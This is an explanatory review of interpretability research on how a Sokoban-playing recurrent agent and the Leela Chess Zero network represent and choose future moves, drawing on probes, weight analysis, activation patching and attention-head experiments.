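The probe might be working out the agent's moves from other information in the memory, but it can't work out much. The smallest probe has 160 weights and only computes weighted sums of the memory at one square, so it can't trace a route. Whether a box can travel along a corridor depends on walls several squares away and on where the agent can stand, so the network must already have combined the relevant information about the rest of the board. The comparison with the raw board supports this, though an untrained recurrent network would have been a stricter comparison, because it also spreads information between squares. Copies of the agent saved early in training partly make up for the lack of that test. Probes read the map much less well from the earliest copies, although a half-trained agent may also be less predictable.

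The network may store only information related to the plan, which the probe then turns into arrows. For example, the memory might record that a square lies on a promising route and where the walls are, and a probe could combine these into a fairly good guess at a direction. Mini PacMan shows that probes can pick up something that is only correlated with the plan. The pictures of plans taking shape are also hard to interpret, because Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the memory after the third round of each move but used them on earlier rounds too. A missing arrow in an early round could mean that the network hadn't yet planned that step, or that it held the information in a form the probe wasn't trained to decode.

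The edits are the best answer to these doubts because they test whether the network uses what the probe reads. Some information that probes read well fails this test. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict, with an F1 of 74%, which box the agent would move next, but editing that information changed the agent's behavior as intended only 5.5% of the time. In a nine-layer agent that Bush and colleagues also studied, probes read box routes somewhat better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but edits to those routes worked much better at the sixth. The eighth layer may hold a copy of a plan the network has already made.

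The box arrows in the main agents pass this test far more often. Editing them changes where the boxes go, and in the corridor levels, an arrow for the agent's path changes what the agent does with a box. This would be hard to explain if the arrows existed only in the probe, so it is good evidence that the network plans. The weights determine how the network produces the arrows and how it settles on one route when two are possible.

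## The planning algorithm read from the puzzle agent's weights

Probes showed that the Sokoban agent's memory contains a map of future moves, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of that computation through the weights of a trained agent. Several popular interpretability tools, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, worked poorly on this network. The researchers instead inspected the agent's memory piece by piece and studied the weights connecting the pieces.

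### The channels that hold the plan

Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The first number from every square in a layer forms a grid with the same layout as the board, and so does the second, and so on. Each of these grids is called a channel, and the three layers have 96 in total. A path channel marks the squares where a box or the agent will later move in one direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square, so high values at three squares side by side mean three pushes to the right.

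Of the 96 channels, 59 carry the plan. Twenty of these hold box moves in a single direction, ten hold the agent's own moves, and 29 combine information from several directions. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets and other objects, eight hold only the agent's next move, and 21 are channels the researchers couldn't label. Some channels mark a move with a negative value instead of a positive one. In many, the whole grid is shifted by a square or two, and the researchers had to correct the shift before they could read the channel.

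To check the labels, they used linear regression to predict each channel's values from five features of the present board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and 12 features of the future, such as the squares from which a box will later move left. They then repeated the regression with only the present-board features.

| What the channels hold | Number of channels | Correlation, future moves included | Correlation, present board only |
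|---|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 20 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent moves, including the next move | 18 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Several directions combined | 29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Targets and other objects | 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No label | 21 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The object channels depend mostly on the present board, while the path channels depend much more on what happens later. The figures for path channels are probably too low, because the regression accounts only for the moves the agent eventually made. Path channels also show how strongly the network favors a move, and they can include routes that the network later rejects.

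Researchers fit a probe to predict what the agent will do, which doesn't train it to detect routes the agent considers and abandons. A channel is part of the network itself, so researchers can see an abandoned route there and look up the weights that produced it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes and didn't find several plans represented at once, but the path channels do hold competing routes at the same time, at least briefly.

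The channels also show roughly when a move will happen. Bush and colleagues could barely read this timing from the memory. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover steps from about 10 to 50. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. Suppose the agent will push a box right from a square now and push one down from the same square 20 steps later. The short-term "right" channel holds the first push, and the long-term "down" channel holds the second. The long-term "down" channel constantly feeds into the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel blocks this transfer until the agent has pushed the box right. The second push then moves into the short-term plan.

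### Growing a route from both ends

The network updates its memory with kernels, three-by-three grids of weights that it applies at every square. If a kernel has a large weight for the neighbor on the left, any activity there spreads one square to the right.

This is enough to extend a route. Number the squares of a corridor from left to right, and let r(x) be the value of the "box right" channel at square x. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, each update is roughly

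r_new(x) = a · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1) + s(x)

The weight a extends a route forward from a box, the weight b extends one backward from a target, and s(x) is what the network adds or subtracts because of the objects on the board.

Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 7. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6, so a finished route has high values on those six squares.

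- In the first update, s makes squares 1 and 6 active, since they are the starting points of the first push and the last.
- In the second, the forward weight activates square 2 and the backward weight activates square 5.
- In the third, the same weights activate squares 3 and 4, and the two pieces meet.

Growing the route from one end would take six updates instead of three. The kernels applied to the board image can also detect a box or target several squares away, so the first pieces may be longer than one square.

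Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights that lengthen these pieces plan extension kernels. Some extend a route in a straight line, and others add turns by connecting channels for different directions. For example, if a box will move down onto a square, a turn kernel can activate "right" at that square. The same connection works in reverse, so a planned push to the right can activate "down" at the square above. The straight kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

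On their own, these kernels would extend the route past both ends. In the corridor, they would activate square 7, as if the agent should push the box off the target. The network prevents this by adding negative values at places where a route should end, such as walls, targets and squares next to boxes. Some of these values come directly from the picture of the board, and others from the channels that mark targets and other fixed features. After each move, the new picture cancels that move in the plan in a similar way, so the plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out.

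The kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, because they specify which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it. Planning researchers call this a transition model, and the agent learned it from rewards alone.

Each kernel extends a route by only one square at a time. The network speeds this up by keeping copies of the same kind of channel in several layers, so a route can grow by one square in each of those layers. On a 20-by-20 level, routes extended seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. A shallower network should need more moves to complete its plan. Anokhin and colleagues observed this when they applied Bush and colleagues' probes to their own recurrent Sokoban agents. An agent with two layers had a less complete plan at first, but caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels.

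### Choosing between two routes

Sometimes a box can reach its target in two equally good ways. Label the squares of a small area as follows, with a box on A, a target on I and a wall at E:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | wall | F |
| G | H | I |

The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, through D, G and H, or right twice and then down twice, through B, C and F. This example assumes the agent has room to stand wherever it needs to. In simplified form, the network works as follows.

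- In the first round, the network marks A with both "down" and "right", because either could be the first push. It also marks H with "right" and F with "down", the last push of each route.
- In the second, the forward kernels mark D with "down" and B with "right". The backward kernels mark G with "right" and C with "down". Both routes are now complete.
- In later rounds, the turn kernels strengthen the connection at each corner. At A, meanwhile, "down" and "right" suppress each other, and the stronger of the two gradually eliminates the other.

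This last process is the winner-takes-all mechanism. Connections between the channels for different directions let activity in one reduce activity in the others at the same square, so a small lead grows. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each round doubles a direction's strength and subtracts its rival's. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the values become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, and then 1.04 and −0.04, which leaves only "down" active.

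Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes of this kind. Both were about equally active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one, which began with "down", shut off the other. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero and reran the level, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network uses these connections to choose between the routes, and that it had represented both before choosing.

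Only short-term channels compete in this way. If the long-term channels did too, a push planned for much later could lose to one that the agent was about to make from the same square, and the network would have to plan the later push again.

Another experiment tested why the network chooses one route over another. The researchers built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of seven, and wrote both routes into the memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both but kept the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger signal. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network kept the shorter one. It seems to select whichever route connects first or more strongly, without directly selecting for shortness. It still usually finds the shortest route, because a shorter route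 takes fewer updates to complete.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a route to a value function, and partly for this reason they call the network a mesa-optimizer.

### Backing out of a dead end

A network that always extended its routes straight ahead would often get stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues used a 20-by-20 level with a tempting wrong turn to see how this network recovers.

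A route grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction where it can continue up or turn left. The straight kernels are stronger, so it continues up. It meets a wall, turns, and soon runs into another wall, where the network produces a strongly negative value. The plan extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so this value travels back along the route and erases it. Once the upward branch at the junction has weakened, it no longer suppresses the left branch, and the route grows left until it joins the piece that started from the box.

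This lets the network backtrack without a separate procedure, and it relies on kernels that work in both directions. The backward kernels built this route outward from the target, and the forward kernels carry the signal that it failed back toward the target. When a route that started from a box fails, the backward kernels carry that signal back toward the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the explanation by making the negative values near the second wall positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its planned route went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned move lost more than half its strength in one step just after a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighbor positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for short-term channels,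 where negative values also help choose between routes and avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They suggest that filtering out those cases would improve the result.

The research began with the maze network described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, whose mechanism clearly resembles the Sokoban agent's. Both spread a negative mark back from a place where a path fails, but the maze network marks every dead end, while the Sokoban agent erases routes it has already tried to build.

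### From the plan to the next move

To move a box along its route, the agent has to get to the correct side of the box and push. To push a box down, for example, it must stand on the square above. One kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel and shifts it up by one square, so that the agent's move is marked on the square where the agent will stand. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. This supports the earlier suspicion that the network derives most of the agent's path from the boxes' routes.

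The network then picks out the first move from the whole plan. Four of its channels, one for each direction, isolate the planned move at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting the box channels from the agent channels. Four more channels spread the result across the board, where the final layers read it and output an action. Taufeeque and colleagues edited both sets of channels to make the agent take a randomly chosen action, and the edits worked very reliably.

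These edits show that the researchers found the last step between the plan and the agent's behavior. They are weaker evidence about the plan itself, because similar edits could control an agent's next move even if it had planned no moves beyond that one.

To find out how much the agent depends on its stored plan, the researchers replaced selected channels with values computed from a single step, which removes what those channels had built up over earlier moves. On medium levels, doing this to all 59 plan channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also tested 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The number of channels therefore explains only part of the difference.

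The other channels may still be important. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so the network can easily find the targets again and doesn't need to remember where they were. Completely removing one of the channels that mark targets and other objects changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. Without its stored plan, the agent still solves over 40% as many levels as before, perhaps because it can often plan enough within a single step.

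### Larger boards

If the account of plan extension is correct, it should help explain why the agent fails on very large boards. The agent could solve the 20-by-20 level with the wrong turn, but not versions 30 or 40 squares wide. It failed on those because routes in the path channels weakened as they got longer and faded out after about 10 to 15 squares, so the pieces from the box and the target never met. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where it did not need longer routes.

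Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. Without further training, the agent then solved the 40-by-40 version. It also solved simple zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before.

A rough calculation shows why such a small change could matter so much. Suppose each square passes on 80% of the signal's strength to the next. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves about 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows as it travels. The real network limits how large its values can get, but it still became unstable when the researchers used a factor of 1.4 on the 40-by-40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

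The experiment is a good test of the explanation because the researchers used what they had learned from the weights to repair a failure. It doesn't fully isolate plan extension, though, because the kernels they scaled include the plan extension kernels but also have other functions. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels was less successful, so something outside those channels evidently helps to maintain long routes.

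### Comparison with a textbook search

Taufeeque and colleagues call what they found a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". *More Sophisticated Search*, on artint.info, describes the textbook version of bidirectional search, in which a program builds a single path once its forward and backward searches meet.

Searching from both ends saves work because the number of possible positions grows quickly with distance. If every position has three successors and the goal is ten moves away, a search from one end may have to examine about 3¹⁰, or 59,049, positions at its final depth. Two searches that each go five moves deep may have to examine only about 2 × 3⁵, or 486, positions at their final depths.

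The Sokoban network has the main parts of this method. It starts at both ends, uses kernels to extend routes in either direction, and connects the pieces when they meet. It also has a rule for what to try first, since straight extensions are stronger than turns, and it can abandon a route that fails.

An ordinary Sokoban program searches through positions, each of which includes the location of the agent and every box. An open 8-by-8 area with four boxes has about 38 million such positions. The network's kernels instead work with the area's 64 squares and extend the routes of all the boxes at once. This takes far less computation and suits a convolutional network well. But a route that looks good for one box may get in the way of another, and the network has to resolve such conflicts by strengthening some routes and weakening others.

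An ordinary search program also keeps a frontier, a list of positions to explore, and chooses which one to expand next. The network has no such list and applies the same kernels to every square in every round, which spreads whatever is active.

The network also lacks an equivalent of the records that let some search programs guarantee a good result. A*, for example, tracks the length of each path and can use this to find the shortest. The network can select a route of 13 squares over one of seven if the longer one has a head start. The researchers also describe no lasting record of the branches it has already tried, and the lack of one would help explain how its plan can get stuck in a loop.

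Even programs can have trouble getting the two searches to meet. If each search follows one branch as deep as it can before trying another, the two are likely to pass each other, as *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* discusses under *Bidirectional Search*. In *Bidirectional Search That Is Guaranteed to Meet in the Middle*, Holte, Felner and colleagues (2016) presented the first heuristic algorithm that avoids this, because neither of its searches goes past the midpoint of the solution. The network has no such guarantee, and on large boards its routes can fade before they meet.

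Despite these differences, the procedure still qualifies as search because it can represent two complete routes, compare them and keep one, which is more than simple look-ahead requires. But it compares routes by the strength of their signals, which depends on how each route grew as well as whether it works.

### What the account leaves out

The analysis doesn't explain how the agent coordinates several boxes. For example, the agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, and then returning to the first, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, also sometimes makes the network choose a different route for no apparent reason.

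Some of the 21 unlabeled channels may hold information about the plan in a form that nobody has recognized. The regression predicted these channels much better when it included future moves, with a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.16. However, the researchers consider them not very useful to the network, and the small loss from resetting the 37 channels outside the plan is consistent with this. Many of the labels are also informal, and the researchers marked several channels "unclear" in their notes.

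The kernels are also less tidy than the explanation. The researchers' diagrams of averages over many kernels show clear forward and backward patterns. When the researchers plotted the kernels between "box down" channels one by one, most didn't show the ideal pattern. The average may still describe what the kernels do together, but it would be hard to predict from it how any one kernel behaves.

The detailed account comes from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC agents of the same size learn the same algorithm when trained on Sokoban, since agents trained by different groups perform similarly and also benefit from extra time to compute. They say they can't prove this, and that a network with a different design, or one trained on another game, might plan quite differently. Size is another obstacle to generalizing from this network. In *Reverse-engineering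 a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the agent's 1.28 million weights with the 124 million in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The Sokoban network was also unusually easy to read because its memory is laid out like the board, so a plan looks like a line of arrows across it.

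## Intervention experiments: future moves inside a chess network

The Sokoban agent was small enough for researchers to read much of its algorithm from its weights. Nobody has done this for a strong chess network. The one Jenner and colleagues studied has about 85 times as many weights, and a plan in chess also has to allow for an opponent. Jenner's team relied mainly on interventions, changing a small part of the network's activations and measuring how much less it favored the right move. Their results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions. Whether it compares lines of play, as search requires, is less certain.

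### Leela without its tree search

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues left out the engine's tree search and ran the network for a single forward pass on each position. The network still plays well without search. A bot that uses only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

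Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes tokens (words or pieces of words). Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads that move information between squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares.

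The policy output scores each possible move using only the final numbers at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Any information that affects a move's score must therefore reach one of those squares by the last layer. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also store information about *future* moves on the squares involved, so they looked there.

The designers built some knowledge of chess into the network. For every square, its input specifies which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. Another component adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board, not only from the two squares involved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related design and reports that it added over 100 rating points to the full engine and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.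 These design choices make it easier for the network to represent where pieces can go, but they don't program it to look ahead.

The network was also trained on games that an earlier Leela network played using tree search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, its policy output learns to match how often the search explored each move. Nobody showed the network how to find those moves in one pass, so any look-ahead inside it is learned. But training a network to match a search program may favor look-ahead more than most kinds of training do.

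### Using a weaker network to find hard positions

Even a strong human player handles many positions by intuition, so Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where intuition would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. Then they compared Leela with a much weaker chess network that has only 390,000 weights, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

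- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The third condition was necessary because the player's next move often depends on the opponent's reply. If two replies were equally good, the researchers wouldn't have known which future move to look for.

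They also used the weak network to make the altered positions that activation patching requires. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but had little effect on the probability the weak network gave it. From these, they chose the change that affected the weak network's move probabilities least. Such a change ruins the winning move for a reason the weak network mostly doesn't detect, so patching should reveal whatever Leela computes that the weak network doesn't.

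In the puzzle described earlier, where Black takes the knight on g6 and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and Black's king, so a pawn there would block the rook's check two moves later.

### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original puzzle, one square in one layer at a time. They measured the damage by how far the log odds of the correct move fell. If Leela gives the move a probability p, its log odds are

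log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, because the two positions initially differ only there. In the late layers, the most important square was the destination of the first move, which the policy output reads directly. Both results follow from the architecture. Surprisingly, the destination of the *third* move, h4 in the example, was also very important in the middle layers. Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average.

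A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. Lowering the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, so the probability falls to 0.153 / (1 + 0.153), or about 13%. The same reduction lowers a higher probability by a smaller proportion. If Leela assigns a move a probability of 90%, the odds fall from 9 to about 1.37, and the probability falls to 58%.

A square might matter for an ordinary reason, such as being close to the enemy king, so the researchers compared the third move's destination with the square that had the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 (all except the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves). These largest effects averaged only 0.55 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. The third move's destination had more than three times that effect.

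### Attention heads that connect present and future moves

If Leela uses information about the third move to choose the first, that information has to move from the third move's square to the first move's square. Only attention can move information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

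In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The researchers set this weight to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is a striking effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. The timing is also consistent with this head moving information between the two squares, since the third move's square is most important just before layer 12 and the first move's square is most important afterward. But in most puzzles the effect of this one weight was smaller than 1.5, so the head can't be the only route the information takes.

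Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found that in 78 of the 360 heads, attention follows the moves of one type of piece (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). In a knight head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network could use its rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there.

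To test this, the researchers took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked all information leaving that move's destination square through them. They left open only the connection between the piece's starting square and its destination, so the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles in which the best line continued past the third move, since those have further consequences to work out. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The result therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, which would be hard to explain as general damage to the network.

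The piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses too, such as finding which pieces are under attack now. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to fully explain how the network looks ahead.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. They modeled it on L12H12, which compares two squares to decide how much information to pass between them. Let t₁ and t₃ be the destinations of the first and third moves, and let h(y) be the 768 numbers at square y. The probe gives every square a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

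score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = e^score(y) / Σ e^score(z), adding up over all 64 squares z

U and V are learned tables of weights that reduce each square's 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The probe gives a square a high score if its 32 numbers match those from the first move's destination. A second probe of the same form starts from t₃ and finds the square the piece comes from.

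The first probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it predicted the right destination in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. This is higher than the under 2% expected from random guessing because even an untrained network preserves some information about the board. When *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the analysis on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria, the probe scored about 90%.

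This probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the main Sokoban probe, so it could compute more of the answer itself. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. He added that the interventions are less obviously about future moves but show what the network actually uses.

The chess experiments show that Leela relies on information about a future move, but nobody has replaced that information with a different future move and seen Leela play accordingly. Bush and colleagues did the equivalent in Sokoban, where they could write a new route into the agent's memory and make the agent follow it. Jenner told Filan that removing the direction found by the chess probe often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes to the activations, and his team had no edit that made Leela switch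 to a chosen alternative.

### How much depends on the choice of puzzles

The selected puzzles are only 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve the results. Still, they selected positions where look-ahead was likely. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because in a failed puzzle they wouldn't have known which of many wrong lines to look for. The 92% figure therefore applies to hard puzzles with one clear solution that Leela finds.

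The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first and second moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. Most of the effects are weaker when the two squares differ. For L12H12, the main comparison then reverses, and removing the weight that links the third move to the first does less damage than removing the other 4,095 weights.

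The effects vary even among the selected puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they are often large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, because the mechanism would probably be hard to switch off, but that heuristics are often enough to find the move. The interventions can't test this guess directly, because when heuristics are enough, disrupting look-ahead won't change the move, whether or not the network is looking ahead.

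### Looking further ahead

Cruz studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by type. Each type's label lists the destinations of the moves in order, with a new number for each new square. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three destinations are different.

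Cruz used these labels to extend the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz tested the fifth move on the puzzles from the original study and the seventh on about 2,200 new ones chosen by looser criteria. Patching the fifth move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on what happened just before that move.

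| Destinations of moves 3, 4 and 5 | Example type | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent lands where the player just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three are different | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player lands where the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The same ranking holds for moves 1, 2 and 3, and partly for moves 5, 6 and 7. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and to a small extent from the seventh, often directly to the first move's square. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned one general mechanism for several distances instead of a separate rule for each. The architecture makes this plausible, since one head can connect several future moves to the present one in a single layer. There are exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 mainly carries information from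 the third move, although Cruz's hypothesis implies it should come from the fifth.

The seventh move seems close to the network's limit. Patching its square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. In the type that Cruz probed, the probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz's summary that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead is accurate only in this weak sense.

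Different heads matter in different types of puzzle. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in longer puzzles that don't. In three-move 123 puzzles, no head stood out. The best-understood part of the mechanism may therefore be specialized for sacrifices, and it isn't clear which heads matter when the opponent's reply lands on a different square.

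### The missing opponent

Patching the destination square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had little effect on Leela, even though a chess player who looks ahead has to consider such replies. In Cruz's experiments, the fourth move's square didn't have a significant direct effect either.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. They chose puzzles with obvious replies, so the network may not need to store much about those replies. Hiding a reply may also not make the first move look any worse. Without information about the opponent's best defense, the network would rate White's attack at least as highly as before. Patching can detect information that supports the correct move, but it would tend to miss information about replies that the move already overcomes.

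Leela does represent the opponent's replies. In puzzles of type 12345, where every move has a different destination, Cruz's probes found both sides' moves with high accuracy, though the fourth move, made by the opponent, was harder to find than the fifth, made by the player. The network may use this information indirectly, or hardly use it at all.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which information about the opponent's defenses clearly affects the network's choice of move. The researchers broke a newer Leela network down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. One of Black's rooks would defend the pawn, but a knight blocks the rook's path. The network has a feature that marks squares defended by an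 enemy rook, and it is active on the knight's square but not on h7. When the researchers copied the feature to h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. But the feature describes what the rook defends now, so the experiment doesn't show that the network works through a reply.

### Does the network compare lines of play?

All of the original experiments followed a single line of play, so they could show look-ahead but not search. Jenner pointed out to Filan that the results fit two different procedures. The network might judge each move it could play now by working out good continuations. Or it might start from a promising future move, such as checkmate on h4, and work out how to prepare it. Only the first procedure clearly involves weighing alternatives.

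Jenner's team tested this on a few positions with two ways of starting a winning attack. When they intervened on either move alone, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, its evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as one would expect if the value output depended on the better of the two lines. The team never published the test, because they didn't find a reliable way to collect many suitable puzzles.

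Cruz ran a larger test on 609 positions, selected from about 4 million Lichess puzzles. In each position, Leela had to give two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to one reply by the opponent, and then at least 70% to one next move of its own. The first and third moves of the two lines had to end on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate, because Leela seems to treat those differently. Cruz then made small changes to each position that spoiled both lines, and patched one square at a time.

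Patching the destination of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is weak evidence of search, because the policy output turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose A and B have equal scores and all other moves have negligible probability, so A and B each have a probability of about 50%. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to about 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, even though A's score is unchanged.

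Patching the destination of B's *third* move also often made Leela more likely to choose A. This result is more informative because the policy output doesn't normally read that square when it scores either first move, so the information must have affected the choice through earlier computation. The simplest explanation is that Leela rates B partly by what it leads to, so A becomes more likely when B's later moves look worse. L12H12 seems to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to its first.

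Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network. They identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of Leela's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of the 100 in each set. Where Leela rated one move much higher, the overlap was only 1.63%. They describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidates, and in one example they also recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. But separate features for separate moves aren't strong evidence of search. The policy output scores each move from its starting and destination squares, so a network that used only heuristics could show the same separation.

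Cruz's result goes some way from look-ahead toward search. The network scores every legal move, and in these positions its scores for at least two of them seem to depend on later moves. The output then favors the move with the higher score. That would satisfy a minimal definition of search. The search would be shallow and narrow, and the only comparison found so far takes place at the output, whereas the Sokoban agent's routes compete inside the network.

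The evidence is also weaker than it is for a single line. The effects were smaller, partly because the probability was already divided between two moves, and they varied with the type of puzzle. The detailed results cover four types, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. All the positions involved close decisions, so the results don't show whether Leela examines alternatives when one move looks much better from the start. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, since a network that had memorized patterns several moves long might need information from the same squares.

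## Does look-ahead decide what the chess network plays?

The patching, attention and probe results show that Leela uses information about later moves to choose its first move in some hard puzzles. In 2024, the LessWrong writer p.b. argued that a network could produce all of these results without looking ahead, by learning patterns several moves long. Later research also found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead seems to work normally and an earlier layer favors the winning move, but the network plays a different one.

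### Patterns that are several moves long

The objection comes from *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an exchange between p.b. and Jenner. It uses the puzzle from the original study, in which White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. A network might first learn that knight to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work, but it would learn the exceptions with further training. For example, the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

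Such a network would still need information about whether the rook can safely use h4, so removing that information would hurt its performance just as patching hurt Leela's. On this view, the experiments show that the information is present, but not how the network computed it.

The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions. If the training games never included a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a network that looked ahead could still find the block by computing where the bishop can go after the rook's move. One that had learned only the pattern would play the sacrifice anyway.

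Jenner saw no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn the pattern for exactly those squares, or for their mirror image as well. It could also learn the more general fact that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, which would also apply when other pieces capture there. Generalizing further eventually leads to a search algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and took the attention results as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms for future moves in many positions. Cruz later found similar mechanisms for moves at several distances into the future, which gives this some further support.

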